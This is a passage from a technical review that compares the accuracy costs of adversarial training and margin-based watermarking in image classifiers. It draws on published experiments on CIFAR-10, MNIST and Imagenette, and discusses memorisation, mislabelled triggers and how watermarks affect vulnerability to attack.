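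That conclusion goes further than the measurements allow. The proof needs a gap between all possible images of the two classes, but Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the datasets, as they acknowledge. In thousands of dimensions, samples can be far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap. In the worked case above, two random inputs will typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of their 10,000 weak numbers. By a rough calculation, even the closest pair among 50,000 inputs would differ by about 4, while the attack changes each number by only 0.06. The inputs would look well separated by Yang and colleagues' test, even though the theorem proves a trade-off in this case.

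The measurements rule out the simpler explanation that adversarial training at the usual bound requires a network to give conflicting labels to the CIFAR-10 images. It would require this if the classes alternated like those in Zhang and colleagues' example.

Yang and colleagues' training results are stronger evidence against current methods. Their ordinary network scored 93.81% on CIFAR-10's test images, compared with 83.51% after adversarial training and 84.46% to 85.55% with three versions of TRADES. The adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on its training images, classifying 99.84% of them correctly and about 93% under attack. This performance didn't carry over to the test images, where its robust accuracy was 43.51%.

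One study attributes the lower accuracy to two weaknesses of the training methods. Some methods do not make the network's scores change slowly enough around each image, and those that do generalise poorly to new images. To improve generalisation, the researchers added dropout, which switches off random units during training. This raised the test accuracy of one version of TRADES from 85.55% to 86.43% and its robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised test accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

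On SVHN, dropout nearly closed the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks. A version of robust self-training without unlabelled images reached 95.19% test accuracy, 1.5 points below the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the best robust model with dropout was still 7.4 points behind. Better training evidently helps, but most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 remained after adding dropout.

Poor generalisation, where a network fits its training images but fails on new ones, also doesn't show whether the network needs a better training method, more images or both.

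### Margins wider than necessary

Adversarial training may also push the decision boundary further from some images than robustness requires. Ordinary training tends to leave most images close to the boundary, and adversarial training has to move it away again. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu (2019) trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The smallest margin of any image grew while the average margin shrank, even after the classifier classified every training image correctly. They saw a similar pattern in deep networks.

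Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argue in *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2021) that adversarial training moves the decision boundary too far in some directions, so that the region of one class covers inputs that should belong to another. They propose adding helper examples with deliberately wrong labels. Suppose an attack alters a photograph of a cat so that an ordinary network classifies it as "dog". Adversarial training labels the altered photograph "cat". The helper example changes the photograph further in the same direction, beyond the limit on the attack's size, and has the label "dog". Together, the two examples keep the boundary outside that limit but not far beyond it.

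*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) compared adversarial training with helper examples to other methods on a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 85.95% with helper examples and 83.50% with plain adversarial training. Robust accuracy against AutoAttack was almost the same, at 47.28% and 47.67% respectively. This suggests that some of the usual accuracy loss is not necessary for robustness.

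Liang and colleagues' method adjusts the bound for each image. It leaves an image unaltered if a previously trained network misclassifies it. Otherwise, it allows changes of up to 5/255 for images near the decision boundary, 10/255 for those at a middle distance and 15/255 for those far away. The new network also learns to copy the scores that a second, mildly robust network gives to unaltered images. The method reached 85.32% test accuracy and 48.49% robust accuracy, slightly better than plain adversarial training on both.

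It is hard to say how much of this comes from the margins, because the method also changes the loss and adds the teacher. When Liang and colleagues varied the bound from 3/255 to 7/255 for images near the boundary, test accuracy stayed within about half a point. Treating more images as near the boundary, and so narrowing their margins, had a larger effect. It raised test accuracy from 85.32% to 87.71%, but still lowered robust accuracy against PGD from 55.58% to 52.13%.

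Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, use the term "helper adversarial examples" differently. They save the altered image when the network first misclassifies it during the attack, keep its correct label, and train on both this milder example and the full-strength one. On CIFAR-10, this raised one method's average test accuracy over five runs from 82.11% to 83.99% and left robust accuracy against AutoAttack practically unchanged at about 50%. With another method, test accuracy rose from 81.06% to 83.71% and robust accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

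Some of these gains recover accuracy that the underlying methods had lost. Hameed and Buesser started from methods that prevent robust overfitting, which occurs when robust accuracy falls during long training while test accuracy continues to rise. Between its most robust point and the end of training, their plain adversarially trained network rose from 82.03% to 84.37% in test accuracy but fell from 48.04% to 42.64% in robust accuracy. Choosing when to stop training can therefore change test accuracy as much as the helper examples do.

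### Newer results and what remains in dispute

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether images near the boundary need full-strength attacks during training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the correctly classified images that an attacker could push across the boundary with a change of at most 0.8/255. Training with only such tiny changes to these images, or none at all, hardly affected the network's robust accuracy, and the tiny changes also improved its test accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images destroyed much of the robustness.

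This supports the idea that some of the pushing in adversarial training is unnecessary. However, the threshold is only a tenth of the usual bound, and if few images fall below it, changing how the network trains on them could not affect robustness much.

Wang and colleagues instead attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between images and the network's hidden layers. In their view, adversarial training makes the network ignore changes that it should register. Their method weakens the attack on images near the decision boundary. It also mixes two altered versions of the same photograph and trains the network to give the mixture an answer midway between its answers to the two versions before the attack. If the mismatch were the main cause of the loss, correcting it should recover a good deal of accuracy. On a ResNet-18, test accuracy rose from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy against AutoAttack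 from 46.74% to 47.94%. On a larger ResNet, test accuracy was practically the same as with plain adversarial training, at 87.54%, and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The method may be useful, but these gains are too small to show that the mismatch causes most of the loss.

Network size made a bigger difference. With plain adversarial training, Wang and colleagues' larger ResNet was more accurate than the smaller one by 4.6 points on unaltered images and 4.2 points under AutoAttack.

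The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey does far better than both, with 93.6% test accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues used fairly small networks and no extra data, which probably explains much of the difference. Since Mądry and colleagues' model, test accuracy has risen by more than six points and robust accuracy by almost thirty.

Results on ImageNet photographs depend heavily on the version of the task. Restricted ImageNet has a few broad classes and a small perturbation bound. On it, Yang and colleagues' ordinary network had 93.47% test accuracy. Adversarial training gave 90.33% test accuracy and 82.25% robust accuracy, and one version of TRADES gave 92.27% and 79.90%. Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, is much harder. Wang and colleagues' most robust model had 47.96% test accuracy and 22.12% robust accuracy on it. TRADES was more accurate on unaltered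 images, at 51.14%, but slightly less robust, at 20.02%.

Robust models have improved in both test accuracy and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the dataset, and therefore any conflict in its images, has not changed. Fragile features are therefore unlikely to account for most of the accuracy that early robust models lost. A shortage of data and poor generalisation explain the loss better, and they are probably parts of the same problem. Excessive margins seem to be a real but smaller cause, accounting for perhaps two or three points of lost accuracy on a ResNet-18.

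An inherent conflict between robustness and accuracy could still explain part of the remaining accuracy loss. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is sound, and nobody has shown that photographs lack features that predict the label well but that an attack can easily change. Even the best CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the last points of robustness lowered accuracy the most, so correcting those failures might reduce test accuracy more than the gains so far suggest.

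## Do the two costs have the same causes?

Stronger watermarks and stronger adversarial training both usually lower test accuracy, so a common cause is plausible. Researchers who compare the two have done little to test for one.

### Who makes the comparison

Bansal and colleagues come closest to claiming a common cause. They call their trade-off similar to the one in research on adversarial robustness, and mention that accuracy also falls in "other forms of robust training", implying that their watermarking is one such form. Their experiments measure how well the watermark survives and how much accuracy falls, but don't investigate why it falls. They also point out that someone attacking a classifier changes the image and leaves the weights fixed, whereas a thief changes the weights while the triggers stay the same.

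Kim and colleagues take their PGD search directly from adversarial training, but they attribute the loss of accuracy to the triggers' labels, which contradict the training data. Ngo and colleagues also look for causes in the individual watermark. They attribute ROWBACK's lower accuracy to the way it trains the network layer by layer, even though its triggers are adversarial images.

In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) combined adversarial training with a set of 100 triggers in one network. They expected adversarial training to make the triggers harder to learn, because it makes the network less likely to treat single images as exceptions. They also expected the triggers to create small regions of odd behaviour that an attacker could exploit. These reasons explain why each method might weaken the other's protection,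 but not whether the two methods lower accuracy for the same reason.

Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2023), in *Elevating Defenses*, ran a similar experiment. They trained small networks with watermarking alone, with adversarial training alone, and with both. Some of their triggers were unrelated images, and others were training images altered by more than the adversarial training bound (on Fashion MNIST, up to 0.3 instead of 0.15). The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

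| Training | MNIST | Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.57 | 93.64 |
| Adversarial training | 99.20 | 86.91 |
| Unrelated triggers | 99.36 | 90.96 |
| Unrelated triggers and adversarial training | 99.02 | 85.42 |
| Altered triggers | 99.45 | 92.29 |
| Altered triggers and adversarial training | 99.03 | 86.49 |

If adversarial training and watermarking lowered accuracy for separate reasons, their combined loss should roughly equal the sum of their separate losses. On Fashion MNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 6.7 points and unrelated triggers lowered it by 2.7, a total of 9.4, but together they lowered it by only 8.2. With altered triggers, the separate losses add up to 8.1 points and the combined loss was 7.2. A partly shared cause would produce this overlap of about one point. But each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the paper reports no spread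 between runs, so the overlap could be due to chance. The MNIST losses are too small to compare. The triggers also had no margin, so the experiment provides little evidence about the watermarks that lower accuracy most.

### The two kinds of training side by side

The table compares two watermarks with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, using CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

| | Margin-based watermark | Randomized smoothing | Adversarial training |
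|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on the protected images | Always wrong | Chosen by the owner, usually wrong or meaningless | Correct |
| Protected images | 100 triggers | The trigger set | All 50,000 |
| Weight of each one in training | About 500 ordinary images | About one ordinary image | One image |
| What changes during training | The trigger's colour values | The network's weights | The image's colour values |
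| How the training program picks the change | PGD searches for the worst | At random, averaged over many draws | PGD searches for the worst |
| Does the network also train on unaltered ordinary images? | Yes | Yes | No |

The randomized smoothing watermark uses each trigger once per pass. Assuming that ordinary and trigger batches are about the same size, it doesn't lower accuracy by giving triggers hundreds of times the normal weight. Accuracy probably falls because the network has to find parameters that still produce the owner's labels after a large random disturbance, and such parameters may be less suited to the original task.

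Adversarial training and the margin-based watermark differ most in their labels. Adversarial training teaches the network to give the correct label throughout a small region around each image, as it should on the test set, while the margin-based watermark teaches it to give a wrong label throughout such a region.

A model with a single weight $w$ shows why this matters. Suppose the model multiplies its input by $w$, the correct weight is 1, and the average squared input is 1. With unlimited ordinary data, its average squared error is $(w-1)^2$. Now add one trigger with input 1, the wrong label −1 and a loss weight of $\lambda$. Training minimises

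$$(w-1)^2 + \lambda (w+1)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the best weight falls to 0 and the error on ordinary data rises from 0 to 1. If the trigger had its correct label, 1, the second term would be $\lambda(w-1)^2$ and the best weight would stay at 1 for any $\lambda$. A neural network can fit a wrongly labelled trigger as an exception, which this model can't do, but a margin makes the exception harder to keep separate from ordinary data.

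### Why similar curves prove little

The resemblance that Bansal and colleagues noticed, in which a stronger setting lowers accuracy, would probably appear even if the causes had nothing in common. Let $A(\theta)$ be the loss on ordinary images and $B(\theta)$ the loss for some additional goal, and suppose training finds the weights that minimise $A + \lambda B$. Let $\theta_1$ be the best weights for a small $\lambda_1$ and $\theta_2$ the best for a larger $\lambda_2$. Then

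$$A(\theta_1) + \lambda_1 B(\theta_1) \le A(\theta_2) + \lambda_1 B(\theta_2)$$
$$A(\theta_2) + \lambda_2 B(\theta_2) \le A(\theta_1) + \lambda_2 B(\theta_1)$$

Adding these gives $B(\theta_2) \le B(\theta_1)$, and the first line then gives $A(\theta_1) \le A(\theta_2)$. Putting more weight on the additional goal therefore never reduces the loss on ordinary images. This is true whether $B$ is the loss on a set of triggers, the consistency term in TRADES, or a penalty on large weights.

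The proof covers the training loss at an exact minimum, and test accuracy can behave differently. Still, we should expect a downward curve from almost any second goal. To find out whether the causes are the same, we have to consider what each explanation of the accuracy loss in adversarial training implies for a watermark.

### Five explanations applied to watermarks

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost in adversarial training to the network giving up accurate but fragile features. Zhu and colleagues found that watermarks with wrongly labelled triggers make a network easier to fool. If watermarking lowered accuracy for the same reason as adversarial training, the network should be harder to fool on ordinary photographs. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem also doesn't predict a loss from watermarking, because it concerns robustness averaged over all inputs, and a network could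 keep a margin around 100 triggers while using fragile features everywhere else.

Fragile features may still matter in another way. The margin stops a network from recognising a trigger by faint details, so the network uses shared features instead, and this lowers its accuracy on test images. Losing the faint details does no harm in itself, because they did not help the network classify those images.

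CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are too far apart for overlapping margins to force accuracy down. By Yang and colleagues' measure, even the closest are more than ten times the watermark's margin apart. Test sets do sometimes contain near-copies of training images, so a mislabelled cat could still conflict with a nearly identical cat in the test set, but a few such pairs can't account for 529 extra mistakes.

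If Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation, a shortage of training images, holds for watermarking, the accuracy cost should shrink as the owner collects more data. In the margin-based objective, however, a trigger's weight grows with the number of ordinary images, so extra data doesn't dilute its influence. In the one-weight model, the error remains even with unlimited data. No published experiment seems to vary the amount of training data for a margin-based watermark. Li, Maharana and Guo trained on half of CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points, compared with 5.3 in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The larger drop is consistent with a shortage of data, but Li, Maharana and Guo also used a smaller network.

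A shortage of data should also produce a large gap between training and test accuracy, but in Zhu and colleagues' margin-based model the gap was less than three percentage points.

The evidence fits the prediction that better training would recover some accuracy. Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 surrogates regained much of the lost accuracy while keeping most of the triggers, as did their source model after further training, though none kept the full watermark. But this is weak evidence for a common cause, since two different kinds of training could both have room for improvement.

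Margins wider than necessary seem to lower accuracy in both cases. Kim and colleagues' source model became more accurate as they narrowed the margin, and the surrogates' much smaller margins were enough to keep most of the triggers. But the content of the triggers evidently matters a great deal too, because blended photographs lowered accuracy far more than single ones.

The two costs also differ geometrically. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from a correctly labelled image, which is harmless until the boundary enters a region that should belong to another class. A mislabelled trigger already lies in such a region, so the model misclassifies inputs within even a narrow margin around it.

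### How adversarial training treats unusual images

Adversarial training looks almost like the opposite of watermarking in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that adversarial training lowers accuracy partly because the network fails to memorise unusual training images. Some of these images have wrong labels and are better ignored. Others are correctly labelled but rare, such as a photo of an odd-looking kind of cat, and memorising them would help the network recognise similar images in the test set.

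Adversarial training lowered the test accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 95.25% with ordinary training, 92.77% when the straight-line distance between the original and altered images was limited to 0.25, and 81.62% when the limit was 1. Accuracy on the unaltered training images fell by nearly the same amount, from 99.98% to 97.23% and 86.03%, so the adversarially trained networks had failed to learn many of those images.

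To check which images these were, Sanyal and colleagues measured self-influence, which is how much more likely a network is to classify an image correctly when the training set includes that image than when it doesn't. This is high for images that the network can only get right by memorising them. The training images that an adversarially trained network missed, but an ordinary one learned, had higher self-influence than their class average. Sanyal and colleagues also found pairs of very similar training and test images, both of which the adversarially trained network got wrong and the ordinary one got right.

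They found these pairs by searching for them, so the pairs illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how much accuracy is lost through it. With the larger bound, the network misclassified about 7,000 training images, which seems too many for all of them to be rare or mislabelled. Some adversarially trained networks misclassify hardly any. One of these, Yang and colleagues' network, was still about ten points less accurate than an ordinary network on the test set, so a failure to memorise can explain only part of the loss.

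Adversarial training makes wrong labels harder to memorise but doesn't prevent it. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, and networks trained with plain adversarial training or TRADES did not learn those wrong labels. They then gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network learned every label, while an adversarially trained one missed 997, of which 994 belonged to the randomised images. If they used all 60,000 training images, 9,000 had random labels, and the adversarially trained network still learned almost nine in ten of them.

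In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) provide a further test by deliberately reducing memorisation. They trained the network to match both the usual label and a running average of its own past predictions for each image, which discourages it from becoming too confident about difficult images. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this lowered final test accuracy from 84.82% to 82.79% and raised final robust accuracy against AutoAttack from 41.84% to 49.62%, which fits Sanyal and colleagues' account. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, however, it raised test accuracy from 56.32% to 58.72% and robust accuracy from 23.40% to 24.55%, so memorising difficult images evidently doesn't always help test accuracy.

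*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo et al., 2025) criticises research in this area for not distinguishing rare but correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones. A network should learn from a photo of a lobster against a cluttered background, but not from a photo of a crab labelled "lobster". A watermark's triggers are mislabelled like the crab, but the owner wants the network to learn the wrong labels.

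### Why the watermark forces memorisation

An adversarially trained network can leave a hard-to-fit image misclassified because a single image adds so little to the average loss. If the network misclassifies one of 50,000 training images with a cross-entropy of 5, that image adds 5/50,000, or 0.0001, to the average loss. If learning the image would raise the average loss on the others by more than that, training will tend to leave it misclassified.

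A trigger in the margin-based watermark has about 500 times as much weight, so the network usually learns it, and Kim and colleagues' source models matched every trigger.

The watermark therefore makes a network memorise, with a margin, the sort of image that adversarial training tends to leave unmemorised. If Sanyal and colleagues are right, adversarial training lowers accuracy partly because the network memorises too little, while the margin-based watermark lowers it by forcing the network to memorise mistakes.

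The contrast is less sharp when adversarial training fits atypical images. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that adversarially trained networks learned almost all the atypical training images, even under attack, but their robust accuracy on atypical test images stayed at about 10%. Learning the atypical images raised accuracy on similar test images when there was no attack. But in CIFAR-100 experiments that varied the number of atypical training images, learning them also harmed performance on typical images.

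This is the closest parallel to the watermark because in both cases the network has to keep a margin around an image that doesn't fit in with its neighbours, and accuracy on other images falls. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports a related result on CIFAR-10. Late in adversarial training, robust test accuracy fell when the training data included the hardest images and rose when it left them out. This doesn't show that hard images also lower ordinary test accuracy.

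### Can a network learn wrong labels with a margin?

Kim and colleagues suggest that a network of fixed size has difficulty learning a large trigger set along with the ordinary data. Dong and colleagues' main experiment makes a simple lack of capacity an unlikely explanation. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a wide ResNet to keep that label when the image was changed by up to 8/255. With TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on these labels, with and without an attack. It therefore learned tens of thousands of wrong labels, with wider margins than the watermark needs for its 100 wrong labels.

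The experiment shows that a network can fit the wrong labels, but such a network is useless for classifying new photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can also stay accurate. The difficulty is more likely to lie in finding weights that do both.

The training method also mattered. Plain adversarial training learned the correct labels almost perfectly but failed to learn the random ones. Changing the network, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the size of the bound did not help. TRADES did learn the random labels, and Dong and colleagues argue that this is because part of its loss uses unaltered images. The network began to memorise the random labels on these images in the first 25 passes through the training data, and only later learned them for the altered versions.

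Plain adversarial training has no such easy start, and its gradients are less stable. A small change in the weights can make PGD produce a different altered image, which makes the gradient jump. Let $K$ measure how fast the gradient can change as the image changes, and let $\epsilon$ be the attack bound. Dong and colleagues prove that the jump can exceed the change in the ordinary gradient by up to $2\epsilon K$. To check their explanation, they started training with the loss on unaltered images and gradually increased the share of the loss that came from altered ones. Plain adversarial training could then learn the random labels too.

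Kim and colleagues' trigger loss has the same form as the version that failed, since it uses only altered triggers. It still works, probably because there are few triggers and the ordinary images keep their correct labels. Dong and colleagues' networks also kept learning when only some of the labels were random. The jump in the gradient can be larger when the bound is wider, which may be one reason Kim and colleagues' results varied more between runs at wide margins.

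### Wrong labels and robustness in theory

Memorised wrong labels can make a classifier easier to fool even when its test accuracy stays high. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove this for any classifier that fits all its training labels, under certain conditions. Take a bounded region $\mathcal{C}$ that contains a share $\mu(\mathcal{C})$ of all inputs, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. Each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. If the number of training examples satisfies

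$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(\mathcal{C})\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an attacker who can move each input by up to $\rho$ can fool the classifier on at least a quarter of $\mu(\mathcal{C})$.

With that much data, many of the well-populated balls will contain a mislabelled training example. Any two points in such a ball are at most $\rho$ apart, so an attacker can move a correctly classified input to the mislabelled example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

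But the theorem can require an enormous amount of data. MNIST images have 784 pixels. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and the region includes every possible image, covering it takes $5^{784}$ small cubes, or about $10^{548}$. Paleka and Sanyal's rougher estimate is that the theorem would require $10^{784}$ examples. The requirement can be much smaller if the inputs are concentrated in a small part of the space, but nobody has shown that photographs are concentrated enough.

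Paleka and Sanyal also prove that the requirement can't be much weaker without further assumptions. They describe a simple task in which some classifier fits an enormous number of wrong labels and still becomes almost perfectly robust as the dimension grows. But real networks become much easier to fool when they memorise label noise in only 50,000 MNIST images. They attribute the difference to the kinds of boundary that networks tend to learn, but for neural networks this remains a conjecture.

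The theorem doesn't explain the watermark's accuracy cost. It concerns inputs that an attacker has altered, and a classifier could satisfy it while making no mistakes on the unaltered test set. It also requires far more data than 100 triggers provide. The idea behind the proof still applies. An attacker who can move an image by $\rho$ can reach an ordinary mislabelled trigger from at most $\rho$ away, or from at most $\rho + \epsilon$ away if the trigger has a margin of $\epsilon$.

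The effect of wrong labels on robustness also depends on which images have them. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on a version of CIFAR-10 that people had relabelled, with about 9% of the labels wrong. A network that learned all of these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while random mistakes at the same rate reduced robustness more. People had mostly mislabelled unusual images, which are probably far from most other images.

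This resembles Li, Maharana and Guo's finding that test accuracy fell about five points less when the mislabelled trigger photographs were ambiguous than when they were the clearest ones. One experiment measured robustness and the other test accuracy, but in both, wrong labels did less harm on images that were already hard to classify.

### The missing experiment

The simplest way to separate the effect of the margin from that of the wrong labels would be to train a margin around 100 correctly labelled images, giving them the same weight as a watermark's triggers. No published study appears to have done this. Kim and colleagues compared random labels, the wrong label to which an ordinary model gave the highest probability, and the one to which it gave the lowest, but they did not test correct labels.

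A full test would use the same 100 photographs four times. The table shows the CIFAR-10 test accuracy, in per cent, of the two versions that Kim and colleagues trained.

| Labels on the 100 photographs | Without a margin | With a margin of 5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 93.10 | 87.81 |
| Correct | not tested | not tested |

If correctly labelled images with a margin also lowered accuracy by about five points, the loss would not require wrong labels, and the comparison with adversarial training would look much stronger. If accuracy hardly fell, the loss would depend on combining the margin with wrong labels. Watermarking researchers have had little reason to run this test, because an unrelated classifier would also label most of these images correctly, so the images would not identify a stolen copy.

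Frontier stitching is probably the closest published watermark. Boenisch explains that half of its triggers are adversarial examples, while the other half do not fool the model. The owner then shifts the decision boundary slightly by adversarial retraining. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, frontier stitching hardly lowered accuracy. This suggests that small changes to the boundary need not reduce accuracy much, but the method doesn't train a region around each trigger with PGD.

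Some work on faster adversarial training also attacks only part of the data. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) attacks only the images that are easiest to attack and trains normally on the rest. This made training 2 to 3.5 times as fast, with similar robustness. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) tests a version that alters a random quarter of each batch. That version could be adapted to always alter the same 100 images and average their loss separately.

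The best evidence so far is an indirect comparison. When Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a network on all of CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell by 5.7 points with a bound of 4/255 and 12.6 points with a bound of 8/255. The margin-based watermark lowered accuracy by four to five points with a bound of 5/255, although it protected only 100 images. It would be surprising if the margin around 0.2% of the images caused a loss that large by itself.

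But those 100 images together count as much in training as the rest of the training set. Concentrating so heavily on a few images might reduce a network's accuracy even if their labels were correct. To rule that out, the control would have to give its images the same emphasis. For Bansal and colleagues' watermark, the equivalent test would add the same noise to the network's weights while it learned correctly labelled images.

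## Does a watermark make a model easier to fool?

Most experiments have found that watermarked models are easier to fool than unwatermarked ones. The main exceptions are watermarks whose triggers have correct labels. If watermarks lowered accuracy for the same reason as adversarial training, we might expect them to make models harder to fool, as adversarial training does.

This is evidence against the idea that a watermark trades accuracy for robustness the way adversarial training does, though it doesn't rule out every shared cause.

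### Attacks on watermarked models

Zhu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 models trained on Imagenette in two ways. Their universal attack used one fixed change, chosen to fool the model on as many images as possible, and could alter up to 200 pixels (less than 0.5% of an image). Their per-image attack used a separate change for each image and could alter up to 50 pixels (less than 0.1%). The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded, with standard deviations.

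| Model | Triggers | Universal attack | Per-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatermarked | None | 2.44 ± 0.80 | 32.36 ± 1.76 |
| Entangled | Images with a stamped pattern | 83.20 ± 4.55 | 84.76 ± 5.04 |
| Randomized smoothing | Images with a stamped pattern | 71.04 ± 11.24 | 72.48 ± 12.76 |
| MEA-Defender | Images built from two classes | 67.08 ± 11.63 | 80.08 ± 3.88 |
| Margin-based | Mislabelled photographs | 12.28 ± 1.37 | 38.88 ± 0.66 |

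All four watermarks made both attacks more successful. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. The entangled watermark and randomized smoothing teach the network to associate a pattern with one class, whatever else the image shows. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern can still find a change with a similar effect, whether or not it looks like the pattern. The attack moved 80.80% of images from the watermark's source class to its target class with the entangled watermark and 75.20% with randomized smoothing, compared with 8.40% on unwatermarked models.

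The margin-based watermark's triggers are different photographs with random wrong labels, so they share no pattern that a single change could exploit. This probably explains why the watermark raised the universal attack's success by only about ten points.

Even that increase may be partly due to how successful attacks were counted. Zhu and colleagues define a successful attack as one that changes the model's answer, so images that the model already misclassifies shouldn't count. If they were included, they would make up most of the 12.28%, because the margin-based model misclassified 10.2% of the unaltered images.

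The drop in accuracy is a poor guide to how easy a model is to fool. Randomized smoothing lowered test accuracy by only 1.1 points here, but the universal attack became almost 30 times as successful. The margin-based watermark lowered accuracy by 8.5 points but was much harder to exploit. A stamped pattern can evidently create a serious weakness without much effect on how the model classifies ordinary images, which rarely contain anything like it.

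Zhu and colleagues also argue that a stronger watermark makes a model more vulnerable. As evidence, they recovered a pattern from a surrogate of the MEA-Defender model. This pattern fooled the original watermarked model on 47.88% of images, compared with 15.88% for a pattern recovered from an unwatermarked model. A thief who has copied a watermarked model can therefore use the copy to attack the original.

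But the argument doesn't hold across methods. In the same study, the margin-based watermark survived extraction much better than randomized smoothing did, and it left the model much harder to fool. How easily a model is fooled seems to depend more on the kind of trigger than on how well the watermark survives.

### Does the margin add any robustness?

The two attacks in the table are not the best test of the margin-based watermark. They alter a few pixels by large amounts, while margin training protects the triggers against small changes to every pixel. Robustness to one kind of change often doesn't extend to the other.

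Zhu and colleagues therefore also attacked the models with five steps of PGD, which is much closer to the search used in margin training. The margin-based model was more robust than a model with the same kind of mislabelled triggers but no margin. This is the best evidence that the watermark has something in common with adversarial training. The robustness probably carries over because ordinary images pass through the same layers as the triggers. If PGD on the triggers makes those layers respond less to faint changes, the model should also be slightly more robust on other images.

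The comparison didn't include an ordinarily trained model without a watermark, so it doesn't show whether the margin offset all the harm from the wrong labels. A second comparison suggests that it may not have. Zhu and colleagues adversarially trained a margin-based watermarked model and an unwatermarked one on the ordinary images, and the watermarked model remained less robust throughout. They published these results only as a graph, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

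They then looked for a shortcut that might explain the gap. They searched for a single pattern that, when subtracted from the mislabelled photographs, would make the model label them correctly. Adding this pattern to new images lowered accuracy far more than adding random noise did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a pattern designed to change a model's answers will usually do more harm than random noise, even in an unwatermarked model. A better control would be a pattern optimised in the same way against an unwatermarked model. Still, the result fits Paleka and Sanyal's theory that memorised wrong labels make a classifier easier to fool.

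### Watermarks in adversarially trained models

An owner might hope to avoid the problem by combining a watermark with adversarial training. Szyller and Asokan tried this with 100 unrelated images as triggers, such as traffic signs for a CIFAR-10 model, and trained each combination ten times. Thakkar and colleagues later ran a similar test on the two easier datasets. The table shows how the watermark changed the accuracy of adversarially trained models, with accuracies in per cent and falls in percentage points.

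| Study | Dataset | Robust accuracy without watermark | Robust accuracy with watermark | Fall in robust accuracy | Fall in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szyller and Asokan | MNIST | 95 | 88 | 7 | 2 |
| Szyller and Asokan | Fashion MNIST | 69 | 51 | 18 | 7 |
| Szyller and Asokan | CIFAR-10 | 82 | 65 | 17 | 10 |
| Thakkar and colleagues | MNIST | 92.82 | 88.39 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Fashion MNIST | 70.95 | 57.75 | 13.2 | 1.5 |

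Robust accuracy can't exceed test accuracy, so the lower test accuracy may explain part of these falls. But robust accuracy fell by more than test accuracy in every case. The watermark therefore also increased the boundary error, the share of images that the model classifies correctly normally but incorrectly under attack. In Szyller and Asokan's Fashion MNIST models, for instance, the boundary error rose from 18% to 29%.

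The 13.2-point fall in Thakkar and colleagues' Fashion MNIST model means that the attacker could fool it on 1,320 more of the 10,000 test images, or about 13 for every trigger. The triggers were handwritten digits, and no attack within the bound could turn a picture of a shirt into a digit. The watermark must therefore have weakened the model on clothing images through the network's shared weights, much as a margin-based watermark does on ordinary test images.

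Szyller and Asokan were surprised by the fall in robustness because the triggers look nothing like the training images. They suggest that random labels make it easier for an attack to find a change that fools the model. Thakkar and colleagues instead think that overfitting the triggers shifts the decision boundary slightly. A small shift may change few answers on unaltered images, but it can leave many of those images close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed.

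The watermark was unharmed, since Szyller and Asokan's models still matched 97% to 99% of the triggers. The survey *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) cites their study as showing that adversarial training suppresses such watermarks, but the results show the watermark weakening adversarial training instead. Adversarial training does tend to prevent a network from learning a mislabelled photograph when similar photographs have the correct label. A traffic sign has no similar photographs in a set of animals and vehicles, which may be why the network memorised it so easily.

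Szyller and Asokan looked for ways to avoid the conflict:

- They first applied adversarial training to the triggers as well as the ordinary images, then left the triggers unaltered. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy only from 65% to 69% and lowered watermark accuracy from 97% to 90%. On Fashion MNIST, robust accuracy stayed at 51%. The harm therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from training a region around each trigger.
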